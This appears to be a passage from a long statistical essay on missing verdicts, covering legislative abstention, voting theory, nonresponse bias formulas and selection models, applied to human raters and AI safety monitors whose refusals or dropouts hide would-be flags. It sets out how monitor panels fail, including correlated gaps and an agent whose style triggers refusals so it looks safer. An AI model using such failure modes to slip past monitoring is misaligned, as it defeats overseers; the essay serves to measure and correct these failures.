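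The political scientists Jones and Hwang, quoted in the post *Eduardo writes* (2004) on Andrew Gelman's blog, describe not voting as Argentine deputies' "most prominent method of expressing dissent with the official party position". In the Argentine Congress of 1993–95, 32% of votes were missing. An earlier model by Rosas and Shomer assumed that deputies from the same party and province have similar tendencies to abstain. According to *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, it performed adequately compared with a model that ignored abstentions. But there were few roll calls, and of the 20 parties with seats, the results were informative only about the majority and opposition parties.

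Personal ties can also affect who abstains. Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini, in *Abstentions and Social Networks in Congress*, studied every roll-call vote on bills in the 109th to 113th US Congresses. Representatives were more likely to abstain when most of their fellow alumni in Congress did. They also tended to abstain when their party and those alumni wanted different things. If reviewers on a panel know one another, their missing verdicts may therefore cluster on the same items, which is worse for the panel than the same number scattered at random.

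Some legislatures have few missing votes. In the 107th US Senate only 2.58% were missing, and *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (2016) treats them as ignorable, partly because earlier work had found little strategic abstention in the US Congress. Even if every missing vote hid a dissent, the overall picture could hardly change. Estimates for individual senators still could, because the missing votes were concentrated in a small number of senators and motions.

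The Colombian Senate of 2010–2014 is a less convincing case. About 40% of its votes were missing, and *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior* (2021) concludes that leaving them out made the results more uncertain but not wrong. But it also calls for further research into why the votes were missing, and its conclusion isn't secure without that research. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* relied on this conclusion when it analysed the Colombian lower house, where 44% of the data were missing.

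Legislators also miss votes for more mundane reasons. Fortunato and Provins (2017) report in *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information* that in 1999–2000, members of Alabama's House took no position on over 24% of roll calls, compared with under 1% in Wisconsin. They explain such differences by pay, the opportunity to work elsewhere and access to information, and they tested this explanation on more than seven million chances to vote in 99 state chambers. A badly paid member with a second job may be absent regardless of the motion.

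### When a poorly informed voter should abstain

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) argue in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that a lack of knowledge can be a good reason to abstain, even when voting takes no effort or expense. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a constitutional amendment. The people who skipped the amendment were already at the polls, and it came first on the ballot, so neither the trouble of getting there nor fatigue explains the difference.

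Their example has two options, the status quo and an alternative. Everyone wants the alternative if its cost is low and the status quo if its cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost. The uninformed voters believe there is a 90% chance that it is high.

1. Suppose all the uninformed voters follow the odds and choose the status quo. One of their votes can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative.
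2. Only informed voters would do that, and only when the cost is low. An uninformed vote for the status quo therefore matters only when it is wrong.
3. Switching sides is no solution. If all the uninformed voters chose the alternative, each of them would do better by voting for the status quo.
4. Suppose instead that the other uninformed voters abstain. One more uninformed vote now matters only if there is exactly one informed voter, and only by cancelling that voter's correct choice and causing a tie, which a coin toss decides.

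The uninformed voter therefore does better to abstain than to vote either way, despite being 90% sure which option is right. The "curse" is that an uninformed vote does harm whenever it decides the outcome.

The full model adds partisans, who want one option whatever the facts. Just enough uninformed independents vote for the side with fewer partisans to offset its disadvantage, and the rest abstain. For example, if the two partisan blocs make up 36% and 28% of the electorate, and a tenth of the remaining 36% are informed, about 24% of the electorate abstains. If there are too few uninformed independents to offset the disadvantage, all of them vote. In a large enough electorate, the result is almost certain to be the one that fully informed voters would have chosen. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey ran the first laboratory test in *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, and their subjects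 behaved largely as the theory predicts.

Abstention can help even when the experts make mistakes. In a panel with one specialist who is right 90% of the time and two generalists who are each right 60% of the time, all making independent mistakes, the majority is right 79% of the time if everyone votes. If the generalists abstain, the panel is right 90% of the time. The generalists would improve this panel by voting only if each were right more than 75% of the time.

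In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, the abstainers all lean towards the status quo. Their missing votes differ systematically from the votes cast, so counting the ballots would give a biased estimate of what share of the electorate leaned each way. Yet filling in the missing votes would make the decision worse. Such gaps are a problem for an operator estimating a flag rate, but they help one who wants the right ruling on a single item.

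### When silence is bad news

An older argument supports the opposite reading of silence. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 50, every seller above 50 will show proof. The remaining silent sellers will then average 25, so those above 25 will show proof too, and so on down. In the end, only the worst seller has no reason to speak, and buyers are right to treat silence as a score of 0.

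The argument weakens quickly if some sellers have nothing to show, as the accounting theorist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Let λ be the share of sellers who have evidence, and suppose buyers can't tell who they are. A seller with evidence now stays silent if quality is below a cut-off *x*, which equals the average quality of everyone who is silent:

$$x=\frac{50(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\frac{x}{100}\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\frac{x}{100}}$$

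If one seller in ten has no evidence, silence is worth 24 instead of 0. If half have none, it is worth 41, not far below the average.

For a reviewer, who has nothing to sell, "bad news" means the verdict they would rather not give. For a stock analyst, that is "sell". The analyst data fit the weaker version of the argument. Dropped companies did worse than their last ratings implied, but analysts also drop companies for other reasons, such as when a brokerage closes its research department, so treating every dropped stock as a "strong sell" would be an overreaction.

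The two arguments make different assumptions about the person who stays silent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's abstainer knows little, wants the same result as the better-informed voters and trusts that some of them will vote. Grossman and Milgrom's silent seller knows the answer, could easily reveal it and has an interest in hiding it, and the buyers understand all this. A toxicologist who gives no verdict on a toxicology question, in a company where flags delay a launch, looks more like the seller, while one who skips a question about banking software looks more like the abstainer, provided that someone on the panel understands banking software. If nobody does, everyone may abstain because they believe a colleague knows better, and the panel then has no expert verdict.

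### Skips, dropouts and forced choices

People who label data or rate AI outputs often have less at stake than analysts or legislators. An anonymous crowd worker has no party leader to offend, so fear of open dissent should matter less. Pay and distress may be more important reasons for their silence. If every item pays the same, workers earn more for their time by skipping slow items, which are often the ambiguous ones.

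Raters skip items for different reasons, and a form with a single "skip" button gives the analyst no way to separate them. *On the Distortion Value of the Elections with Abstention* (2018) describes two reasons for abstaining that apply to both voters and raters. Indifferent voters see too little difference between the candidates to bother voting, while alienated voters find both too far from their own views. An indifferent rater thinks "flag" and "pass" fit about equally well, and might have chosen either. An alienated rater thinks neither fits, perhaps because the item is harmful in a way the guidelines don't cover, so "pass" would be a poor guess at the rater's opinion. A third reason is that the rater lacks the knowledge to choose, which is what "don't know" should mean.

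Dropout affects the results differently from skipping, because a reviewer who resigns stops giving verdicts on harmless items as well as harmful ones. In a panel of ten content reviewers where five strict ones flag 40% of items and five tolerant ones flag 20%, the average is 30%. If the work upsets the strict reviewers more and three of them leave, the average falls to about 26%, although the content hasn't changed. The operator can partly correct for this using each reviewer's past flag rate from the logs, but the correction fails if the reviewers' standards were shifting before they left.

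Matching the remaining raters to the population by age, sex or country, much as political pollsters weight their respondents, doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, point out that such adjustments can fail when people who don't respond would have answered differently from similar people who do. If the most offended people in every age group skip an offensive item, weighting the age groups correctly still leaves out their ratings.

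If an operator requires an answer to every item, the verdicts that would have been blank may be arbitrary, and the log no longer shows which ones they are. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how forced choice affects the selection of AI judges. "Rating indeterminacy" means that a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. Evaluators usually make each human rater pick one, combine the picks into a single "gold" label for each item, and favor the AI judge that best matches those labels.

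Suppose the human raters and two AI judges all rate both "flag" and "pass" as acceptable for 100 ambiguous comments. Forced to choose, the humans pick "pass" for 80 of them. One judge always breaks such ties with "pass" and scores 80%, while the other always picks "flag" and scores 20%, even though the judges differ on these comments only in how they break ties. The test may therefore select the first judge even if the second is somewhat better on clear cases.

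Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters for a "response set", meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. Across 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by the standard forced-choice method performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. Response sets capture the doubt of raters who are willing to answer, but not the opinion of a rater who found the item too upsetting to finish or who thought an honest answer would cause trouble.

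## What happens when only the remaining votes are counted

An operator who drops the missing verdicts and averages the rest learns E[*Y* | *R* = 1], the average verdict among the reviewers who answered. The operator usually wants E[*Y*], the average if every reviewer had answered. An exact formula for the difference follows from the definition of covariance.

Because *R* is either 1 or 0, the product *YR* equals *Y* when a verdict came back and 0 when none did. Its average is therefore P(*R* = 1) × E[*Y* | *R* = 1]. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

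$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y,R)=E[YR]-E[Y]\,P(R=1)=P(R=1)\,\big(E[Y\mid R=1]-E[Y]\big)$$

Dividing by P(*R* = 1) gives the bias of the available votes:

$$E[Y\mid R=1]-E[Y]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,R)}{P(R=1)}$$

When would-be flags go missing more often than would-be passes, the covariance is negative and the flag rate comes out too low; when would-be passes go missing more often, the rate comes out too high. If whether a reviewer answers is unrelated to the verdict, the covariance is zero and there is no bias, however many verdicts are missing.

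The formula doesn't include the number of reviewers or items, so collecting more verdicts in the same way reduces the random error, but the average still converges to the wrong value.

The same bias also equals the share of missing verdicts times the difference between the answered and the missing ones:

$$E[Y\mid R=1]-E[Y]=P(R=0)\,\big(E[Y\mid R=1]-E[Y\mid R=0]\big)$$

The operator can read the first factor from the log, but the second contains E[*Y* | *R* = 0], the average of the unobserved verdicts.

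### Five monitors that lose their flags

In an invented example, five monitors check each item, and the majority of the returned verdicts decides the outcome. An item passes if the vote is tied or no verdicts are returned. Each monitor would flag a harmful item with probability 0.7 and a harmless one with probability 0.1, and their errors are independent. A verdict goes missing with probability 0.5 if it would have been a flag and 0.05 if it would have been a pass.

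On a harmful item, each monitor returns a flag with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and a pass with probability 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The other 36.5% of verdicts are missing. Flags therefore make up 55% of the returned verdicts, compared with 70% if none were missing. The covariance formula gives the same bias, (0.35 − 0.7 × 0.635) / 0.635 = −0.149, or about 15 percentage points too low.

The effect on the panel's decisions is larger:

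| What goes missing | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7% | 0.9% |
| The same share of verdicts, at random | 68.3% | 0.8% |
| Mostly flags (the example) | 46.5% | 0.2% |
| Mostly passes (the two loss rates swapped) | 88.8% | 6.1% |

Losing 36.5% of the verdicts at random lowers detection by about 15 points because fewer votes remain. If the same number of verdicts is lost, but mainly those that would have been flags, detection falls by another 22 points. An operator who knew only the response rate would expect only the 15-point drop.

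The tie rule accounts for part of the drop in detection. Ties between two options become possible when only four or two of the five votes remain, and under random loss about 17% of harmful items end in a tie or with no verdict. If a coin toss settled those items, detection would be 76.6% under random loss and 57.2% in the example. Having fewer votes would then lower detection by only 7 points, but losing the dissenters would still lower it by another 19.4 points.

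The false alarm rate falls from 0.9% to 0.2%, so an operator who judges the panel by user complaints would mistakenly think it had improved. If most of the missing verdicts are passes instead, the panel catches slightly more harmful items but raises seven times as many false alarms as the complete panel.

A panel needs relatively few extra monitors to make up for random loss. About a dozen independent monitors with random gaps would match the 83.7% that five monitors achieve when they always vote. If the gaps mostly removed flags, it would take about 160, because flags only narrowly outnumber passes among the returned votes. If more than 59% of would-be flags went missing, passes would outnumber flags even on harmful items, and Condorcet's theorem would work in reverse, so larger panels would catch fewer of those items. At a 70% loss rate, five monitors catch 29% of harmful items and 101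 monitors catch only about 13%.

### A thousand items and one reviewer

Missing verdicts distort a rate in the same way. Suppose one reviewer who never makes mistakes checks 1,000 items, split as in the earlier weapons example. Half of the 200 sensitive items and 5% of the 800 ordinary ones are harmful, so the true rate is again 14%.

The reviewer answers 40% of the sensitive items and 95% of the ordinary ones. Within each group, harmful and harmless items are equally likely to get an answer. The log contains 80 verdicts on sensitive items, 40 of them flags, and 760 on ordinary items, 38 of them flags. That makes 78 flags in 840 verdicts, or 9.3%.

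The usual 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 7% to 11%, which excludes the true value. With a million items in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 9.2% to 9.3%, so the estimate would look far more certain but still be wrong.

Election polls have the same problem. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng wrote the bias formula with a correlation in place of the covariance:

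$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between answering and the answer, *f* is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero by design, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, but other ways of collecting data don't guarantee this. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) puts ρ at about −0.005 for Trump voters in surveys before the 2016 US election. That correlation made 2.3 million responses no more accurate than about 400 from a random sample in which everyone replied truthfully.

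Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation for a 60,000-person survey from 2024. For estimating Trump's vote share, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth about 19 randomly sampled ones, and the 88 in Wyoming about 17. The survey had chosen its respondents to resemble US adults in traits such as gender and race, but this did not remove the bias. These figures probably overstate the effect of nonresponse, because they include respondents who did not vote. Adjusting for turnout shrank the average correlation from −0.0044 to −0.0030.

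A panel's operator has an advantage over a pollster because most verdicts come back. The middle factor in Meng's formula is about 52 for the Texas poll and 0.44 for the reviewer with 1,000 items, so a correlation that ruins a poll would barely affect the reviewer's flag rate. But the reviewer's correlation is −0.31, about 70 times as strong as the poll's. As a result, the 840 verdicts estimate the flag rate only about as accurately as 50 verdicts on randomly drawn items would, provided that the reviewer answered all 50.

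Chooi also tried subtracting the expected bias, using the average correlation from 2016. The typical error in Trump's share across the states fell from 13 points to 5. An operator who had measured a monitor's correlation on labelled items could make the same correction. Chooi notes that the method probably worked because the correlations in the two elections were similar. A monitor's refusals could change with its next update, which could make the correction inaccurate.

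Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that this framework is suited only to estimating a single value for a population and does not account for measurement error. They were defending a large COVID-19 survey that they thought served its intended goals well. Both points apply to monitors. A flag rate that is too low by the same proportion every month can still show a rise. And a formula about missing verdicts does not account for mistakes in the verdicts that were returned, which may be the larger problem in a real panel.

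### Adjusting for what the log contains

In the thousand-item example, the log contains the topic of every item, so the operator can recover the correct rate in two basic ways.

Inverse-probability weighting counts each returned verdict as many times as needed to stand in for similar items that got none. If π(*X*) is the chance of an answer given the recorded features, each verdict gets the weight 1/π(*X*):

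$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{weighting}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{R_iY_i}{\hat{\pi}(X_i)}$$

Each verdict on a sensitive item has a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the 40 flags count as 100. The 38 flags on ordinary items each have a weight of 1/0.95, so they count as 40. The total is 140 flags in 1,000 items, or 14%.

Imputation models the verdicts instead of the gaps. The operator estimates μ(*X*), the average verdict among answered items with given features, and uses it as the prediction for every item with those features:

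$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{imputation}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{\mu}(X_i)$$

The model in the weapons example worked this way. It predicted 0.5 for a sensitive item and 0.05 for an ordinary one, which again gives 14%. With only one recorded feature, the two methods are the same calculation. They differ when there are many features and the operator has to assume some shape for the relationship, such as a straight line.

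Filling in each missing verdict with a prediction and treating it as real makes the results look more certain than they are. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in the missing verdicts several times with random draws from a model that predicts them. The analyst repeats the calculation on each completed version of the data and includes the spread between the results in the margin of error.

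A doubly robust estimator combines the two models. It starts with the imputed average and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors on the items that did get a verdict:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\hat{\mu}(X_i)+\frac{R_i\,(Y_i-\hat{\mu}(X_i))}{\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\right]$$

Only one of the two models, for verdicts or for response rates, has to be right for the estimate to be right. Suppose the operator has the right response rates but ignores topic when predicting verdicts, using 9.3% for every item. The prediction is too low for sensitive items and too high for ordinary ones. The weighted errors add 4.7 points, which brings the estimate to 14%. If the operator uses the right predictions but a single response rate of 84%, the errors cancel within each topic and the estimate is still 14%. If both models ignore topic, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at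 9.3%.

All of this assumes that verdicts are missing at random (MAR) given topic. Suppose instead that the reviewer answers 20% of the harmful sensitive items and 60% of the harmless ones. The response rate for sensitive items is still 40%, but only 20 of the 80 verdicts are flags. Weighting scales those 20 flags up to 50, and adding the 40 from ordinary items gives an estimate of 9%. That is better than the 6.9% from dropping the blanks, but still far from 14%.

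Imputation and the doubly robust estimator also give 9%. That estimate fits the log perfectly, because the log would show the same numbers on average if only 50 of the 200 sensitive items were harmful and verdicts were missing at random. A doubly robust estimator still works if one of its two models of the recorded data is wrong, but it gives no protection when the missing verdict itself affects the chance of an answer.

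### A test on missing human ratings

In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) studied these estimators for human ratings of AI conversations. Such ratings come in clusters, because one user asks several related questions or several replies belong to one conversation. As a result, 100 ratings may contain much less information than 100 unrelated ones.

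In one simulation they deliberately used the wrong shape for one or both models, fitting a straight line where the true relationship was curved. The true average was 5. These are the mean squared errors for 10,000 ratings in clusters of 100:

| Correct models | Imputation | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Only the model of the ratings | 0.06 | 2.70 | 0.06 |
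| Only the model of who answers | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

The doubly robust estimator stayed accurate when only one of its two models was wrong. When both were wrong, it did worse than plain imputation, and much worse with only 1,000 ratings (5.40 against 1.96). It is therefore a good default only for an operator who trusts at least one of the models.

Zeng and colleagues also used real ratings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, with 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversation trees scored for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid some of the scores by a rule based on each message's content, then tried to recover the averages. Ignoring the missing scores gave biased averages, with confidence intervals that missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer, but the interval for humour still missed the true value until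 the researchers accounted for clustering.

In a second version, whether a score was missing depended on the conversation so far, as when a reviewer skips an item after reading several upsetting ones. The adjusted averages were closer to the truth for quality, humour and toxicity, and intervals that allowed for clustering were at least 10% wider than those that did not. In a separate simulation, errors were smaller when the model of who answers included a summary of past items than when it used only the current one. This is a reason for panels to log the order in which each reviewer saw the items.

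These tests show that the corrections work when their main assumption holds, which is that the gaps depend only on recorded data. The researchers designed the gaps to meet that assumption, so the tests don't show whether it holds for real raters.

The method also needs every kind of item to have some chance of an answer, so no weight could make up for the two safety questions that Claude never scored in the Manacá study. Response rates just above zero can make the estimate unstable. If a monitor answers 1% of items on some topic, each of those verdicts counts 100 times, and a single mistake can shift the whole estimate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest other kinds of weights as a possible remedy.

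### When the judges share their errors

The five monitors in the example made independent mistakes, which real judges rarely do. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes on the first set of sentence pairs, and to between 1.99 and 2.48 on three other datasets. At the correlation Kohli first measured, the formula for effective votes stays below about 2.6 however many judges are added. Adding 155 similar monitors to offset missing flags would therefore help very little.

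Having a remaining judge vote again does not make up for a missing judge either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a small model vote one, three and five times on each item. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the repeated votes shared nearly all their errors.

Shared errors may or may not make the gaps worse, depending on whether the gaps are shared too. In the extreme case, all five monitors would always give the same verdict, so the complete panel catches 70% of harmful items, exactly as one monitor would. If their gaps are independent, the panel still catches 67.8%, because one surviving flag is enough to carry the vote and matches the verdict the missing monitors would have given. All five flags disappear only once in 32 times.

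But if the gaps also coincide, as they could when all five monitors run behind the same provider's filter, the panel catches only 35%. Any measure of agreement computed from the log would still look perfect, because every item would have either five matching verdicts or none.

Agreement is weak evidence even when every panel member votes. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When some members are missing, unanimity among the rest is even weaker evidence, because the missing members might have disagreed.

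Better ways of combining votes help little. Kohli compared the panels with a simulation of equally accurate judges who voted independently. On the three sets of sentence pairs, the real panels fell 8 to 22 points short. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating each judge's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap. On one dataset, estimating error rates did slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

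Losing a judge can even make a panel more accurate. In Kohli's panel of nine, removing any one of six particular judges raised accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar effect when they removed groups of judges that shared errors. The majority was wrong on 319 answer pairs, and removing one such group made it right on 104 of them. That count leaves out correct majorities that the same removal would have overturned, so it doesn't show that dropping the group would improve accuracy overall. It does show that the effect of missing votes depends on which judges are absent.

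Hossain and colleagues define the majority from whatever votes are available, but they measure how far errors are shared using only the pairs that all ten judges answered. This left 1,133 of 1,195 pairs in their main dataset and 1,885 of 2,000 in another, but only 635 of 800 in a dataset about safety. Their estimate of 2.89 independent votes for the safety data therefore excludes about a fifth of the pairs.

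If judges share more errors on the excluded pairs, the true figure is lower. But many of those pairs may have been close calls rather than refusals, because half the judges scored the two answers separately and the researchers counted equal scores as abstentions.

### Why a robust average does not restore a missing vote

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, propose combining judges' scores with the geometric median instead of the mean. The geometric median is the point whose total distance from all the scores is smallest. A single extreme score can shift the mean by any amount, but the geometric median tolerates arbitrary errors as long as fewer than half of the scores are corrupt. When the researchers replaced 30% of the scores from a three-judge panel with random extremes, the typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, on scores from 0 to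 4.

This method records missing verdicts as wrong scores, because the software that reads a judge's answer replaces refusals, malformed outputs and missing fields with a fixed fallback, such as zero on every scale. The software couldn't read 0.59% of answers on one dataset and 3.38% on another, and the rate reached 33% for the smallest model. A zero far from the other scores has little effect on the geometric median.

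Ignoring the zero recorded for a refusal does not recover the score it replaced, because the method uses only the recorded numbers. Suppose three judges would rate an item's severity at 8, 8 and 3 out of ten. With single scores the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the complete panel gives 8. If one of the judges who would have answered 8 refuses, the software records a 0 instead, and the median of 0, 8 and 3 is 3. If both refuse, the scores are 0, 0 and 3, and the median is 0.

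The theory behind the method excludes this situation by assuming that a judge's score is correct on average whenever the judge doesn't fail. A judge that refuses whenever it would have given a high severity score breaks that assumption, because its remaining scores are too low on average. The experiments don't test this case either, since Acharya and colleagues inserted their zeros at random. Even with random zeros, the geometric median improved little on the mean, reducing typical error by at most 0.3 points for their largest panel. It helps more against scores that are present but badly wrong.

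A fallback can also distort results without anyone noticing. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, the software recorded any unreadable answer as a vote for "A" in the first round and as the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But the software hadn't saved the raw answers or recorded which ones it failed to read, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the debate. They recommend that every report give the number of valid items, the number of readable verdicts and the fallback rule.

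### When dropping the blanks is sound

Dropping missing verdicts does not bias an estimated rate if the chance of getting a verdict is unrelated to what that verdict would have been. This condition generally fails even when the chance depends only on topic, unless topics with different response rates happen to have the same flag rate.

Dropping missing verdicts is also safe when there are very few of them, because the resulting bias can't exceed the share of verdicts that are missing. But even a small bias can matter when flags are rare. Suppose a monitor would flag 100 of 10,000 items, and 80 of those flags go missing. Only 0.8% of the verdicts are lost, but the measured flag rate falls by four-fifths, from 1% to about 0.2%.

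Missing verdicts can bias two AI agents' flag rates without changing which rate is higher. The order holds if the monitor loses the same share of flags for each agent and few verdicts are missing overall. The comparison fails if one agent's writing style triggers more refusals, because the missing flags would make that agent look safer than it is.

The reason votes are missing doesn't matter to the decision on a single item if those votes couldn't change it. This was true of most of the prompts that a filter kept from one of Young and Moody's judges. Ignoring missing votes can also be the better choice when the absent reviewers know little and the rest know more, as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of voting. Neither condition holds when two of five monitors pass an item, one flags it and two return nothing. The available votes favour a pass by two to one, but two more flags would reverse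 the decision.

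## Selection models: modelling the chance of answering

When the reviewer of the thousand items tended to skip the harmful ones, weighting and imputation gave 9% instead of 14%, because neither allows silence to depend on the verdict. A selection model does, by splitting the joint distribution of verdicts and answers into two factors:

$$f(Y,R\mid X)=f(Y\mid X)\;P(R\mid Y,X)$$

The first factor is how often the reviewer would flag each kind of item if it always answered, which is what the operator wants to know. The second is the chance of getting an answer, given the item's recorded features and the would-be verdict *Y*. If verdicts are missing at random (MAR), the second factor doesn't depend on *Y*. In a selection model, it can depend on *Y*, and the analyst tries to estimate how much.

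### The odds of answering

In that example, the log for the 200 sensitive items contains 20 flags, 60 passes and 120 gaps. The reviewer, who makes no mistakes, answered 20% of the harmful items (odds of 1 to 4) and 60% of the harmless ones (odds of 3 to 2), so the odds of answering were one-sixth as high for harmful items.

Call this ratio κ. Bayes' rule then links the missing verdicts to the returned ones:

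$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid R=0)}{P(Y=0\mid R=0)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid R=1)}{P(Y=0\mid R=1)}\times\kappa$$

The odds of harm among the returned verdicts are 20/60, and multiplying them by six gives odds of 2 among the missing verdicts, so 80 of those 120 items are harmful. Adding the 20 harmful items that the reviewer flagged and the 40 harmful ordinary items gives 140 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 14%.

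The arithmetic is exact, but it needs the six, and other values fit the same log equally well:

| Assumed κ | Harmful items among the 120 gaps | Estimated harmful share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (MAR) | 30 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 60 | 12.0% |
| 6 | 80 | 14.0% |
| 12 | 96 | 15.6% |

The reviewer answered 40% of the sensitive items, and 25% of those answers were flags. These two numbers are not enough to determine three unknowns: the harmful share of the items, and the rates at which the reviewer answers harmful and harmless ones. A selection model must get the missing information from an assumption about distributions or from an extra variable.

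### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known selection model in the 1970s. One of its standard uses is the study of wages, which researchers observe only for people who have a job. For a panel, the simplest version concerns a monitor that scores each item's severity. One equation describes whether the monitor answers and the other describes the score:

$$R=1 \text{ if } w^{\top}\gamma+u>0,\qquad Y=x^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon$$

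The recorded features that affect the score are in *x*, and those that affect answering are in *w*. The errors *u* and ε represent the effects of everything not recorded in the log. The model assumes that *u* and ε follow a bivariate normal distribution with standard deviations of 1 and σ, respectively, and correlation ρ. If unrecorded content raises the score and makes the monitor decline to answer, ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the scores are MAR.

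Under these assumptions, the average returned score for items with given features is

$$E[Y\mid x,w,R=1]=x^{\top}\beta+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(w^{\top}\gamma),\qquad \lambda(a)=\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}$$

The last term is the bias. In it, λ is the inverse Mills ratio, the height of the normal curve divided by the cumulative probability. It equals about 0.2 for an item with a 90% chance of an answer, 0.8 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. If the monitor answered an item it was likely to refuse, the item must have been unusual, and if ρ is negative, unusually mild. With ρ = −0.6 and σ = 2, returned scores would be too low by an average of about 0.2 points at a 90% chance of an answer, 1 point at 50% and 2.1 points at 10%.

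Heckman's estimate takes two steps:

1. The analyst fits a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to the answering equation. This uses every item, answered or not, and gives each one an estimated chance of an answer.
2. The analyst computes λ for the answered items and regresses their scores on *x* and λ together. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

The analyst then predicts the score of any item, including the refused ones, using $x^{\top}\beta$ without the λ term. Fitting both equations at once by maximum likelihood is more efficient.

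### Flag-or-pass verdicts

Van de Ven and van Praag (1981), in *The demand for deductibles in private health insurance*, used a version for yes-or-no outcomes. The score becomes a hidden index, and the monitor flags the item if $x^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon$ is above zero. Both errors now have a standard deviation of 1. Every item in the log is a gap, a returned flag or a returned pass, so the likelihood has three parts:

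$$L=\prod_{\text{gaps}}\Phi(-w^{\top}\gamma)\prod_{\text{flags}}\Phi_2(x^{\top}\beta,\,w^{\top}\gamma;\,\rho)\prod_{\text{passes}}\Phi_2(-x^{\top}\beta,\,w^{\top}\gamma;\,-\rho)$$

Φ₂ is the cumulative bivariate normal distribution, which gives the chance that both conditions hold, for instance that the monitor answers and would flag. The analyst finds the β, γ and ρ that make the log most probable, then averages $\Phi(x^{\top}\beta)$ over all items to get the flag rate.

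A flag or a pass carries less information than a score. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, point out that with binary data an analyst can't estimate the intercept without assuming a distribution. The intercept sets the overall flag rate, so the operator's estimate of that rate depends on the assumed distribution. This is a reason to log severity scores even when the panel decides by flags.

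### A monitor that stops partway

Long tasks produce a different pattern of gaps. A monitor may score each step of an agent's work, reach step 40 and then return nothing for the rest of the run. Diggle and Kenward (1994), in *Informative Drop-Out in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, built a selection model for this kind of dropout. It combines a normal model for the sequence of scores with a logistic model for the chance of stopping. A simple form, for a monitor still working at step *j* − 1, is

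$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{stops at step } j)=\psi_0+\psi_1y_j+\psi_2y_{j-1}$$

The log contains $y_{j-1}$ but not $y_j$, the score the monitor would have given at the step where it stopped. If ψ₁ is zero, stopping depends only on recorded scores, and the data are missing at random. If ψ₂ is also zero, the data are missing completely at random.

Suppose ψ₀ = −6, ψ₁ = 0.6 and ψ₂ = 0.1, and the last recorded score is 3 out of 10. The monitor has a 2% chance of stopping if the next step also deserves a 3, and a 43% chance if it deserves a 9. So if the monitor stops after a run of mild scores, we should think a sudden jump in severity much more likely than we did before it stopped.

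Let $p_k$ be the chance of stopping at step *k*, given that the monitor got that far. A run that stops at step *d* contributes this to the likelihood:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_{d-1})\;\prod_{k=2}^{d-1}(1-p_k)\;\int p_d(y_d,y_{d-1})\,f(y_d\mid y_1,\dots,y_{d-1})\,dy_d$$

The first part covers the recorded scores, and the second covers the steps at which the monitor continued. The integral averages over every score the monitor might have given at the step where it stopped. Maximum likelihood then estimates the parameters of the score model together with the three ψs.

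The log never contains $y_d$, so the estimate of ψ₁ comes from the assumption that scores are normally distributed. If the returned scores at a given step, after allowing for earlier ones, lack the upper tail of a normal distribution, the fitted ψ₁ is positive, as though high scores had caused the monitor to stop. But the full set of scores, including the missing ones, might have lacked that tail too.

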